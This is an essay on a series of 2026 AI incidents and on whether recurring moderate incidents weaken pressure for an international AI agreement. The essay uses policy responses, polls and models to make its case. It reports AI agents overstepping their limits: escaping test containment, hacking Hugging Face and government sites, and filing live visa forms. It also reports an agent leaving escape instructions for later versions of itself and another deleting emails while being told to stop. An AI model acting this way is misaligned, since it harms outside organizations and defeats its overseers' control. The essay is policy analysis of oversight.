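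In September 2026 it emerged that OpenAI's agents had put 53 images from ChatGPT users online, breached an Australian government website and tried to hack American ones. On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of episodes in which models had done something an outside evaluator would consider a problem. Most were not known to have caused real-world harm, and some occurred while testers were trying to make the models misbehave.

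That total is less surprising given how many tests the companies run. In one set of tests that a model could complete only by escaping, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5 percent of runs. At that rate, 1.4 million runs would produce 21,000 attempts. But OpenAI took the problem seriously enough to pause training of its most capable models.

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed another set of incidents. A test model had submitted 20 visa applications through a live State Department website, one in May and 19 in August. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the department processed none of them and that the model had not hacked the department's systems. An Anthropic model had also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports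 that Anthropic has since cut off live web access in its internal tests.

### Doubts about the July event

Some experts thought people were drawing the wrong lesson from the Hugging Face break-in. Dan Guido of the security company Trail of Bits called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off." Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that the evidence pointed to OpenAI having weakened its own safeguards and built a poor container, though the company described the model as too capable to contain. That description also works as advertising, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public.

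The other cases lend this view some support. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic, like OpenAI, was testing its models without the safeguards it adds for the public. Anthropic considers its three cases closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's behavior departs from what its makers intend. According to Mills, some people at OpenAI see the Hugging Face break-in as a one-off and expect later incidents to be less severe.

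Better containment would probably have prevented the break-in, as the sceptics argue. But the models still attacked a real company without anyone asking them to, and the disclosures of the next three months make it hard to call that behavior a one-off. However, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the July incident was the most severe the company had seen, so the optimists may yet be right about severity.

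Despite these doubts, Klonick wants compulsory incident reports, independent audits and liability for harm to outsiders, but opposes a legal "kill switch" for AI. Toner, who found the event much more alarming, also wants outside oversight of how companies use their unreleased models. The two disagree more about what happened in July than about what governments should do next.

### Washington in July and in October

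The day after OpenAI's admission, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran announced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. The bill would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and stay able to shut down their models, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. The table compares this response with the official responses to three other disclosures.

| Disclosure | Known harm | Official American response |
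|---|---|---|
| Spying with Claude, November 2025 | A few break-ins among about 30 targets | House hearing the next month |
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Intruders reached internal data and credentials at one company | FBI involvement; a bill the day after OpenAI's admission |
| Tens of thousands of episodes, September 2026 | None known in most cases | Trump created a task force about a week later |
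| Test visa applications, October 2026 | Twenty unprocessed applications; a false police tip | White House demand, the same day, that all AI companies report incidents |

*Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) gives 4 October as the date of the task force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, which is officially called the Super Intelligence Force. The September report may not have been the reason for creating it, since President Trump had already signed an accord with AI executives that month.

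The response to the visa applications suggests that officials had not been getting used to AI incidents. The applications did so little damage that they should otherwise have drawn the weakest response, but the task force told every AI company to disclose incidents immediately, repair the harm and cooperate with the police. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders said. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls the demand a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

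The strong reaction in October has other explanations. The victims in July and August were mostly private organizations, whereas the visa applications went to the federal government. The task force was also only days old, and this was its first case. In Kingdon's terms, people now had the job of responding and were looking for a problem to work on.

The demand was also weaker than it sounded, because the statement didn't specify any penalties, as Curi and colleagues note. Federal guidance in October was voluntary too. The task force first met officially on 15 October, which started a 120-day clock that runs until mid-February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) says the task force commissioned a report on the risks of AI and planned a system for companies to report incidents, but didn't discuss any new laws or rules. *Trump AI task force targets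 AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) says that a month later the task force was considering how to get critical industries to report cyberattacks that use AI. The ransomware reporting law of 2022 shows how long it can take to turn such a plan into a working rule.

American policy had also begun to change before July. In April, Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed security officials because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that in June Trump ordered federal agencies to strengthen their networks against AI-powered attacks and invited companies to submit new models for testing before release. They add that the government then imposed export controls on two Anthropic models for two weeks, which forced the company to withdraw them. The government took these steps in response to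 what models could do, before any had broken into Hugging Face.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor quoted in the same article, doubted that the July incident alone would lead to regulation. But he thought American regulators had now had several "wake-up moments", including Mythos. He was describing an aggregate focusing event, and the October demand fits that idea fairly well.

News coverage is harder to compare than official action. The *New York Times* covered Anthropic's October disclosure the day it came out, and Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quotes its story. Technology sites followed, including Engadget in *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026). Editors had evidently not lost interest, but we would have to count headlines for the same number of weeks after each disclosure to know whether coverage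 was heavier or lighter than in July.

Search data would need even more care. Developers look up "Hugging Face" every day because they use the site, and many people search for "AI agent" because they want one. A fair comparison would subtract each term's normal search volume, which has probably been rising as more people use agents.

### Polls before and after July

Americans were already uneasy about AI before the Hugging Face break-in. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed adults between 22 and 28 June and found that 52 percent felt more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, compared with 50 percent a year earlier. The margin of error was 1.8 points, so this was not a clear change.

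Voters' concern about AI had little political weight when 3,008 registered voters were polled between 29 May and 3 June. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues.

The most useful before-and-after comparison comes from Quinnipiac University, which asked in March and again in September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September, 53 percent expected more harm, little changed from March (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The question may be too broad to detect a reaction to the incidents, because someone can be horrified by the Hugging Face break-in without expecting AI to harm their own daily life.

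In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73 percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Even after two months of stories about break-ins by AI agents, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, while 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous agents.

Comparing different pollsters can produce a false trend. *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (Tech Newsday, 2026) reports that 71 percent of Americans told the Economist/YouGov poll in May that AI was moving too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a figure of 64 percent from an AP-NORC poll in October. The incidents became public between the two polls, but the seven-point difference may not reflect a change in opinion, because the two organizations recruit their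 respondents differently and small changes in wording can easily move an answer by that much.

YouGov's own polls, by contrast, show a partisan split over the risks of AI. In interviews from 18 to 21 September for YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called those risks very serious. The split is even sharper in the longer trend covered by YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, which compares the share of each group concerned about AI causing the end of humanity.

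| | 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

If the incidents were the main cause of this rise, conservatives should have become more worried too, though perhaps they trusted a Republican president to deal with the problem. The comparison also covers three years, and an earlier YouGov report found that concern had already increased during 2025, before any of the large incidents.

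### Resignations, jobs and data centers

Much else happened between July and the September polls. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Public attention to AI's risks surged around that time, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left his company and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. Meanwhile, the heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown in development.

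Several of the most striking polls came out during these warnings, eight weeks after OpenAI's admission. On 18 September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) described a Politico poll with similar findings the same day. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* linked its questions to that week's warnings.

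The warnings were partly a response to the incidents, though. Mills reports that the Hugging Face incident and later ones led executives to call for a slowdown. An incident that frightens a few hundred experts can alarm the public weeks later, when those experts speak up or resign. We can't tell from a poll how much of the alarm would have developed without the incidents.

Many people also dislike AI for reasons unrelated to rogue agents. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about as many said the same about protecting workers. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports opposition to data centers, which became an issue in that autumn's election campaigns. NewsRadio 740 KTRH's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026)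 reported on 21 October that 57 percent of respondents in a poll viewed AI negatively, and the risks they cited included hacking and job losses. People can hold a negative view of AI because of a nearby data center, for example, without having heard of Hugging Face.

### Britain, China and an international agreement

International talks on AI also began before the July incident. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly voted to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. Leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, met AI executives in France in June 2026.

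The Hugging Face break-in prompted some people to ask for stronger measures. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, called for "international cooperation to keep people safe from absolute disaster", along with compulsory testing and disclosure. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI renewed a call for an international ban on superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, but neither he nor Casar could negotiate on behalf of a government.

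The most prominent government proposal came four months later, on 30 November, when the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to reach a "Manchester Compact". According to *We need to draw a line in the sand*, by the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

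The British plan thus includes disclosure of incidents. However, Burnham warned about a tipping point at which AI starts to improve itself without human direction. That is a prediction about future systems, and a government could make it even if no model had ever left a test environment.

In November, Qiushi, the theory journal of China's ruling party, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

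The remark about escaping human constraints could refer to the July break-in or to laboratory experiments, which researchers have been publishing since 2024, in which models deceive their testers or try to avoid being shut down. The incidents may have influenced Beijing and London, but these warnings are too general to establish that. The American task force, by contrast, cited Anthropic's disclosure as a reason for its demand, which was a domestic measure.

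Britain proposed a compact after months of disclosures, which is weak evidence against rapid habituation, since a government that had grown used to them would have had less reason to act. But calling for a compact is a much smaller step than drafting a treaty. Trump also opposes slowing AI development because he fears China would gain an advantage, so the main obstacle may have little to do with attention.

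### Why incident databases can't give the true rate

Testing whether repetition weakens the response first requires knowing how often AI incidents happen. Two public databases that might show this, the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, rely largely on news reports. The OECD monitor's entry on the July break-in, *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach*, consists mainly of a summary and a classification that an AI system generated from press articles.

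An incident has to pass several filters before it reaches such a database. Roughly,

recorded incidents = actual incidents × share noticed × share disclosed × share covered by the news.

Suppose companies notice half of all AI incidents and disclose a fifth of those, and journalists cover half of the ones disclosed. The database then records 5 of every 100 incidents. If companies start to disclose three fifths of what they notice, perhaps because the White House demands it, the database records 15, three times as many, even though AI systems behave as they did before.

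In 2026, all of these shares were probably well below 100%. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations in its July report, and neither had noticed that a model had been inside its systems. Anthropic's first search also missed a case. Toner points out that no existing policy on frontier AI would have required anyone to tell the public, or even the government, about the Hugging Face break-in. Most of the tens of thousands of episodes under review have never had their own news story.

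Delays cause another problem, because incidents often become public long after they happen.

| What happened | When | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Claude broke into an outside system during a test | January | September |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three cases | April | 30 July |
| First test visa application | May | 9 October |
| OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
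| Nineteen more visa applications | August | 9 October |

These incidents happened throughout January to August, but the dates of the news reports make them look like a sudden outbreak that began in July. This is partly because OpenAI's disclosures led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found incidents from months earlier.

What counts as one incident is also unclear. Anthropic's three July cases came from six test runs, four of which involved breaking into the same organization. The visa applications could count as 20 incidents, two episodes, or one disclosure. October was either the worst month of the year or a fairly quiet one, depending on how they are counted.

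Calculating a rate also requires the total number of runs. Six bad runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If a company runs ten times as many tests next year and the rate falls by half, it will have five times as many incidents even though its model is safer. News reports almost never give the number of runs, so nobody can calculate the rate from a database.

A database built from news stories partly measures the response to AI incidents, so it can't give researchers studying habituation an independent measure of the incidents themselves. If editors get bored with rogue agents and stop covering the smaller cases, the database will show fewer incidents just as public attention is falling. A researcher might then conclude that the response per incident had held steady.

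### What about five months can show

The record since Hugging Face's announcement covers just under five months. It gives some evidence against the idea that officials stop responding after a few incidents, because the White House issued its most direct order in response to the least damaging of the large disclosures, the one about visa applications.

The record doesn't show whether the response will weaken over several years. All the large disclosures of 2026 came within twelve weeks, so there has been no quiet period after which the response could recover, as habituation would predict. The disclosures also weren't independent, since one company's disclosure led another to search its records. Boydstun and colleagues found that, on other subjects, similar stories close together can at first increase each other's chances of coverage, so interest could grow early on and still fade later.

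The polls can't settle the matter either. To measure the response to one incident, a pollster would have to ask the same question shortly before and shortly after it. Even then, two polls of 1,000 people each would miss a real change of four points more often than not. Quinnipiac's repeated question is a good start, but its two polls were six months apart, and all the large 2026 disclosures up to the second poll came between them.

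The November midterm elections gave politicians an unusual reason to respond to public worries about AI in September and October, and that reason has now passed. If Congress gives less attention to the next incident, the end of the campaign will be as good an explanation as habituation.

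## Would a steady stream of moderate AI incidents weaken pressure for an agreement?

People who worry about advanced AI often hope for a warning shot, a harmful but survivable incident that persuades people that a much larger danger is real. A pessimist can reply that the world will get a long run of small incidents instead, each making the next easier to ignore. The pessimist's argument has four premises:

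1. Moderate incidents will keep happening before any much larger one.
2. Each will draw a weaker response than the last.
3. Governments will reach an international agreement only at a peak of alarm.
4. Nothing else will put enough pressure on governments if alarm fades.

The argument holds only if all four claims are true. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four were true would be only 41 percent.

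The answer also depends on what the stream is compared with. Even if each incident draws half the response of the one before, it still draws some, so the stream could leave governments under more pressure than no incidents would. It would weaken the pressure only if it also had an opposing effect, such as if it led people to think that AI is safe or dulled their reaction to a much larger incident later.

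### Small incidents before a large one

Moderate incidents are recurring. The day before OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, it disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). More such incidents are likely because AI models have uneven abilities, and a model that can break out of a test may still be unable to hide that it did.

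In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's dangers to appear gradually. They see the 2026 incidents as support for this view, because the agents' behavior became public while the agents were "still far from causing serious harm and incompetent at hiding their traces".

How long a run of moderate incidents lasts also depends on chance. If every incident independently had a 1 percent chance of being catastrophic, there would be a 90 percent chance that the first ten were all moderate, but only a 37 percent chance that the first hundred were. Nobody knows the real probability, so the expected length of such a run is also unknown.

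*Will there be warning shots?*, an If Anyone Builds It web page that accompanies a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, accepts that weaker systems may cause small disasters. But it argues that a system able to kill everyone would not make clumsy mistakes that gave people time to stop it. If so, small incidents would be a poor guide to the large one. *Q&A* (2026), from IST, the think tank that convened the ransomware task force, suggests that people could lose control of AI "gradually, and then suddenly", without a dramatic event to alert them. So the world may well see many more moderate incidents, but it can't count on them to lead up to a larger one.

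### Eight conditions for a warning shot

Researchers who want governments to halt the development of superintelligence have proposed eight conditions for a warning shot to lead to effective action. The table's last column gives a rough judgment of how well the July break-in at Hugging Face met them.

| Condition | What it requires | The July break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event can plausibly happen | It happened |
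| Timely | Governments still have time to act | Probably |
| Visceral | The event makes a strong impression | Weakly, since it hurt nobody |
| Sudden | The harm occurs quickly enough for people to experience "a moment" | Yes |
| Unexpected | The event goes beyond what the audience thought plausible | For many politicians, though not for specialists |
| Attributed | People believe that AI caused it | Yes, after OpenAI's admission |
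| Backlash | People want less AI development, not more | Partly |
| Response available | Advocates have a policy ready | Partly, since a House bill followed within a day |

"Sudden" and "unexpected" are the criteria that a steady stream of incidents is least likely to meet. If harm grows gradually, people can adjust to each step, as they do to slowly rising temperatures. An event that people fully predicted also gives them no reason to reconsider their beliefs, so a tenth break-in by an AI agent will probably not shock anyone who remembers the first nine.

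The same researchers think AI-assisted cyberattacks are especially easy to get used to. Attacks on infrastructure have happened for years, experts have warned of worse ones, and films have depicted them. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security community. On this view, an AI-assisted attack will surprise people only if it does unusually severe harm or the AI contributes far more than people thought it could.

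A steady stream of moderate AI incidents could plausibly weaken pressure for an agreement, and this fits the American response to Colonial Pipeline after years of smaller ransomware attacks. But the Ukrainian blackout is weak evidence that people had grown used to cyberattacks, because it was short and happened far from most of the people who don't remember it.

### Why a near miss may persuade nobody

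People may also dismiss an incident from the start. *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, a 2024 essay on Gwern.net, argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, the worst didn't happen, so anyone who wants to can call the event a minor bug.

The essay's example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. People found the threats funny because the chatbot could not carry them out. Microsoft patched the behavior, users made memes and songs about it, and later models that imitated Sydney were no longer news. The essay compares this to the normalization of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA. According to the essay, people are similarly reassured by the nuclear near misses of the Cold War, because no city has burned in a nuclear attack since 1945.

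If people take each harmless escape as evidence that escapes are harmless, a stream of incidents would be worse for an agreement than no incidents. But Tinsley and colleagues found that near misses can also make people more careful, so the effect depends partly on who explains the incident to the public, and how.

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development argue that an event persuades only people who already have a way to interpret it, can recognize it quickly and know what to do next. If an AI system controlling intensive-care equipment caused deaths at several hospitals, one hospital might blame a power cut, another a faulty update, and a grieving family might suspect murder. By the time investigators identified the AI as the cause, most people might have lost interest or settled on another explanation. They might then worry less the next time they heard that AI may have killed someone,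 because they had heard similar claims before.

Something similar happened on a smaller scale in July. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the Hugging Face break-in implied, even though OpenAI had publicly blamed its own models.

For an AI incident to add to pressure for an agreement, people have to know enough about AI to understand it, but not have heard so many warnings that it no longer surprises them. A steady stream of incidents probably increases understanding and reduces surprise, so its overall effect isn't obvious.

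### Why July mattered when little in it was new

If each incident drew less response than the last, the Hugging Face break-in should have passed almost unnoticed. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, points out that earlier incidents had already shown most of what alarmed people in July:

- Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records.
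- In April, Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model had escaped a test environment and posted on public web pages. The details were deep in a 244-page document.
- On 1 July, security researchers described JadePuffer, apparently the first ransomware attacker to run on AI from start to finish.

None of these drew much reaction from the press or politicians. But after the July break-in, in two letters dated 3 August, the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI's chief executive for a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records.

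Digital Spirits suggests that the July break-in by OpenAI's model made a better story than the ones Anthropic disclosed afterwards, and that people listened because the companies themselves said it mattered. The essay also notes that the July break-in was more serious because the model had found and exploited a previously unknown software flaw.

The earlier incidents may also have prepared officials to take this one seriously, though the essay doesn't propose this explanation. The attorneys general cited reports of earlier "red flags" inside OpenAI, including an agent that had left instructions for later versions of itself on how to escape. After several escapes, a company has more trouble calling the next one an accident, and its critics can call it negligence, so repetition can strengthen the case for action even if it no longer surprises anybody. Officials used this argument in their letters,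 but they might have spoken out even without the earlier cases.

In March, the AI researcher David Krueger had already treated a run of incidents as more alarming than any one of them. In *Rogue AI is already here*, Krueger (2026) called a single incident "a curiosity" but saw a pattern in three within three weeks. One AI agent had published an attack on an engineer who rejected its code, another had deleted a Meta safety director's emails while she told it to stop, and a third had secretly used computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

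The response also lasted beyond the summer. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, including a "kill switch" requirement from a bill he had vetoed in 2024. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, links the order to alarm over rogue AI incidents. Two months later, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the next steps on mandatory standards and oversight.

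*If Anyone Builds It* predicted in 2025 that when AIs tried a little harder to escape, it "won't be news". That was roughly right about April 2026 and wrong about July. The record so far looks like a series of ignored incidents with an occasional one that gets attention, rather than a steady decline in attention. Attention may still decline over several years, but 2026 isn't evidence that the decline has begun.

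### When a calmer response is correct

A weaker response to later incidents would not be a failure if the incidents really were manageable. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that AI will transform society over decades, that people can keep control of it, and that governments should respond to catastrophic risks mainly through resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

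Suppose companies improve their test environments and other organizations improve their defenses, so that the tenth escaped agent reaches nothing valuable and its operators shut it down within minutes. Someone who reacts less to it than to the first has correctly learned that such escapes have become less dangerous, so their calm is adaptive in Meng's terms. A politician who still demanded emergency measures would be wrong.

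Kapoor and Narayanan don't claim that the world has reached that point. They think known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and they blame OpenAI for not using them. But they expect those methods to fall behind as agents improve unless companies invest in better methods. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking.

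The strongest disagreement is about whether small failures resemble large ones. If they do, a long record of contained incidents is good evidence that people can contain the next one. But AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that control is enough without alignment, meaning AI systems whose goals match what their makers intend. A more capable system might behave well only until it no longer needed to. The same record could therefore be reassuring about ordinary break-ins but nearly worthless as evidence about superintelligence.

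People have reason to worry less about the ordinary incidents if escapes become rarer per test and do less damage, and if companies find them sooner, all of which can be checked. If people worry less while none of this improves, they are probably making NASA's mistake.

### More AI as the answer

Alarming incidents can also prompt calls for wider access to AI instead of restraint. Fortune (2026) reports that three days after OpenAI's admission, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that the break-in highlighted how good its models were at cybersecurity, and that it was important to make such abilities available. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, the victim of the break-in, told Axios that safety required "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere."

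*If Anyone Builds It* includes a scenario in which AI companies respond to an AI-assisted bioweapon by asking for permission to build a better pandemic-defense AI as fast as possible. If governments accept this answer, a worse incident could increase the demand for powerful AI, much as mass shootings led Republican legislatures to loosen gun laws.

The companies have an obvious commercial interest in the argument, but it isn't only a sales pitch. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that automated tools for finding software flaws had outperformed unaided people for years. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders came to use them as standard. They also doubt that restricting access to AI can work for long, because freely downloadable models are only months behind the best private ones, whereas nuclear weapons require enriched uranium,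 which is hard to get.

Defense has limits, and the essay acknowledges some of them. Schools, hospitals and power grids often can't afford good security, and governments have invested little in helping them. Better software also doesn't protect a hospital from an AI-assisted pandemic.

Defense and restraint are compatible in principle, since a government could fund hospital security and also negotiate limits on dangerous models. But officials who buy defenses might feel they have dealt with the problem and lose interest in an agreement, like the farmers who took one precaution and neglected the others.

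So far, Americans seem to want some restraint. In a September poll reported in International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026), more than half said that slowing AI development would be good, and nearly three in four said technology companies were doing too little to prevent harm. A CBS News poll that month found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and 86 percent of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll supported independent safety standards for AI companies. A treaty that imposed standards or a slower pace would therefore have more public support than a permanent ban.

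### Agreements without a peak of alarm

Tanker treaties are the best evidence for the claim that an agreement needs a peak of alarm, because the United States and Europe pushed hardest for new rules just after accidents on their coasts. But governments have also negotiated without a fresh shock. Russia started the talks that led to the UN cybercrime convention for its own political reasons, and officials were already revising the International Health Regulations before SARS.

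One argument for optimism is that AI differs from floods, shootings and oil spills because it threatens the leaders themselves. A prime minister can usually live through a flood and stay in office, and so may be tempted to wait for one before paying for defenses. A prime minister who believed that a single AI accident could kill everybody would have no reason to wait. Leaders might then treat AI like a possible war with a rival power and act before any disaster.

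Supporters of this argument cite nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted nuclear disarmament.

But the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on how to disarm, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. They didn't agree to limit nuclear tests until 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to war. Fear for their own lives may have made leaders interested in an agreement, but it also made them afraid of being weaker than their rivals. COVID-19 put a British prime minister in intensive care, but governments still haven't agreed on the annex to the WHO pandemic agreement.

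*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to explain why fear alone may not stop a race. In its model, two rivals each decide whether to deploy advanced AI first, and a disaster would hurt both, whoever caused it. After a warning shot, both may expect a disaster to be worse than they had thought. But this makes leading and following look worse by the same amount, so the advantage of going first is unchanged.

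Suppose a disaster would do 100 points of harm to each side, and the chance of one is 10 percent whichever side goes first. Each side then expects 10 points of harm, whether it leads or follows. If a warning shot raises the estimated harm of a disaster to 1,000 points, the expected harm rises to 100 points in either position, so neither side has a new reason to hold back.

The warning shot could even speed up the race, because the more each side fears a disaster, the more it wants to get there before a rival it considers less careful. Suppose each side thinks its own system has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster and its rival's has a 15 percent chance. If a disaster would do 100 units of harm, going first reduces the expected harm by 10 units compared with letting the rival go first. If it would do 1,000 units, the reduction is 100.

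This result depends on the choices available. If each side can only lead or follow, alarm doesn't help, but an agreement that both could verify would add the option of neither deploying the system. That option becomes more attractive as the estimated damage from a disaster rises. According to the paper, a sufficiently severe warning shot could work if it led governments to change the incentives, for example by making companies liable for harm. Alarm is therefore most useful when somebody has already worked out how the two sides could check on each other.

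Alarm would also have to be shared between countries. YouGov finds that worry about AI is rising in Britain, but in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed, more adults felt positive than negative about AI (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Gallup asked about AI in general, and people who like their chatbot may still want controls on dangerous models. Even so, public fear in one or two countries probably won't be enough to produce a treaty. The decision may depend more on a few officials in the countries that build the most capable systems.

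### How compulsory reports could keep up the pressure

If public alarm does fade, regular statistics could sustain some of the pressure for an agreement. A law would require companies to report incidents, and an agency would publish the total on a fixed date every year. Journalists and opposition politicians could compare it with the previous year's, and a named official would have to explain any increase. None of this requires the latest incident to be shocking. Unemployment figures work this way, and they get attention every month even though hardly anyone hears about most individual job losses.

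A summary of small events can make news by itself. Early in 2026, the AI Incident Database wrote in a blog post that deepfake-enabled fraud had become "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* reported that a study had found such fraud "on an industrial scale". Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, cite this as a caution, because the "study" was an informal blog post. The episode also suggests that a reliable yearly report would find an audience.

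They propose that expert panels sort each type of AI incident into one of six phases, much as health agencies describe the stages of an epidemic. In the "endemic and unmitigated" phase, a harm is routine and efforts to reduce it have not worked. In the "endemic and mitigated" phase, it still occurs, but less often and less severely relative to how much people use the technology. The public might be equally indifferent in both phases, so an official label could make people less likely to assume that a familiar harm has been solved.

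Compulsory reporting gives a fuller record of self-driving car collisions than news coverage does. Companies that test these cars on California's public roads must report every collision, and the state records how many miles the cars drive, so anyone can calculate a collision rate. The news-based AI Incident Database listed only 75 incidents with self-driving cars between July 2014 and February 2025, and none in more than half of those months. Its reports came an average of 170 days late.

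California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable AI models that include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*. California's law requires the state's emergency office to publish an anonymized summary every year, starting in 2027. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California carries out its law will affect AI policy in other states and abroad.

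These laws may still miss many of the incidents that matter. Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that New York's law applies to models that took a lot of money and computing power to train. A small, freely downloadable model can also do harm if someone turns it into an agent, and its developer may never find out. There are no common standards for what to report, and the law gives some companies an incentive not to report.

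Statistics don't guarantee action either, as Kingdon recognized. The United States counts its gun deaths every year, and Congress seldom responds. A yearly report is more likely to maintain attention to an issue between incidents than to overcome determined opposition.

For an international agreement, countries would need to count the same kinds of AI incidents in the same way. Shared reporting might be a good first step, because sharing information is easier to accept than limits on development. Reporting was the core of the International Health Regulations of 2005 and is part of Britain's proposed Manchester Compact.

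### Two imaginary sequences of incidents

The pessimist's premises lead to different predictions depending on whether the incidents get worse. Suppose one incident happens every three months. In a flat sequence, each is about as harmful as a break-in at one company. A rising sequence starts the same way, but each incident is 50% more severe than the one before.

This example assumes that the first incident has a severity of 10 points and that habituation reduces the response to an incident of any given severity by a fifth each time. As in the first section's example, half of the accumulated concern fades between incidents.

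| Incident | Flat: severity | Flat: response | Flat: accumulated concern | Rising: severity | Rising: response | Rising: accumulated concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 13 | 15 | 12 | 17 |
| 3 | 10 | 6.4 | 12.9 | 22.5 | 14.4 | 22.9 |
| 4 | 10 | 5.1 | 11.6 | 33.8 | 17.3 | 28.7 |
| 5 | 10 | 4.1 | 9.9 | 50.6 | 20.7 | 35.1 |

The premise that moderate incidents will keep recurring could hold for years in the flat sequence, but not for long in the rising one, where the twelfth incident would be more than 80 times as severe as the first.

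The premise that each response will be weaker than the last also depends on severity staying flat or rising slowly. With these numbers, responses would grow only if severity rose by more than 25 percent per incident. A slower rise would be more dangerous politically. If severity rose by 10 percent each time, the tenth incident would be more than twice as harmful as the first but would draw less than a third of the response.

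Suppose governments will sign an agreement once alarm reaches 20 points. Alarm never reaches that level in the flat sequence. In the rising sequence, accumulated concern passes 20 at the third incident. But if governments react only to peak alarm after a single incident, as the pessimist believes, they won't sign until the fifth, which is more than five times as harmful as the first. By then they may have little time left to negotiate.

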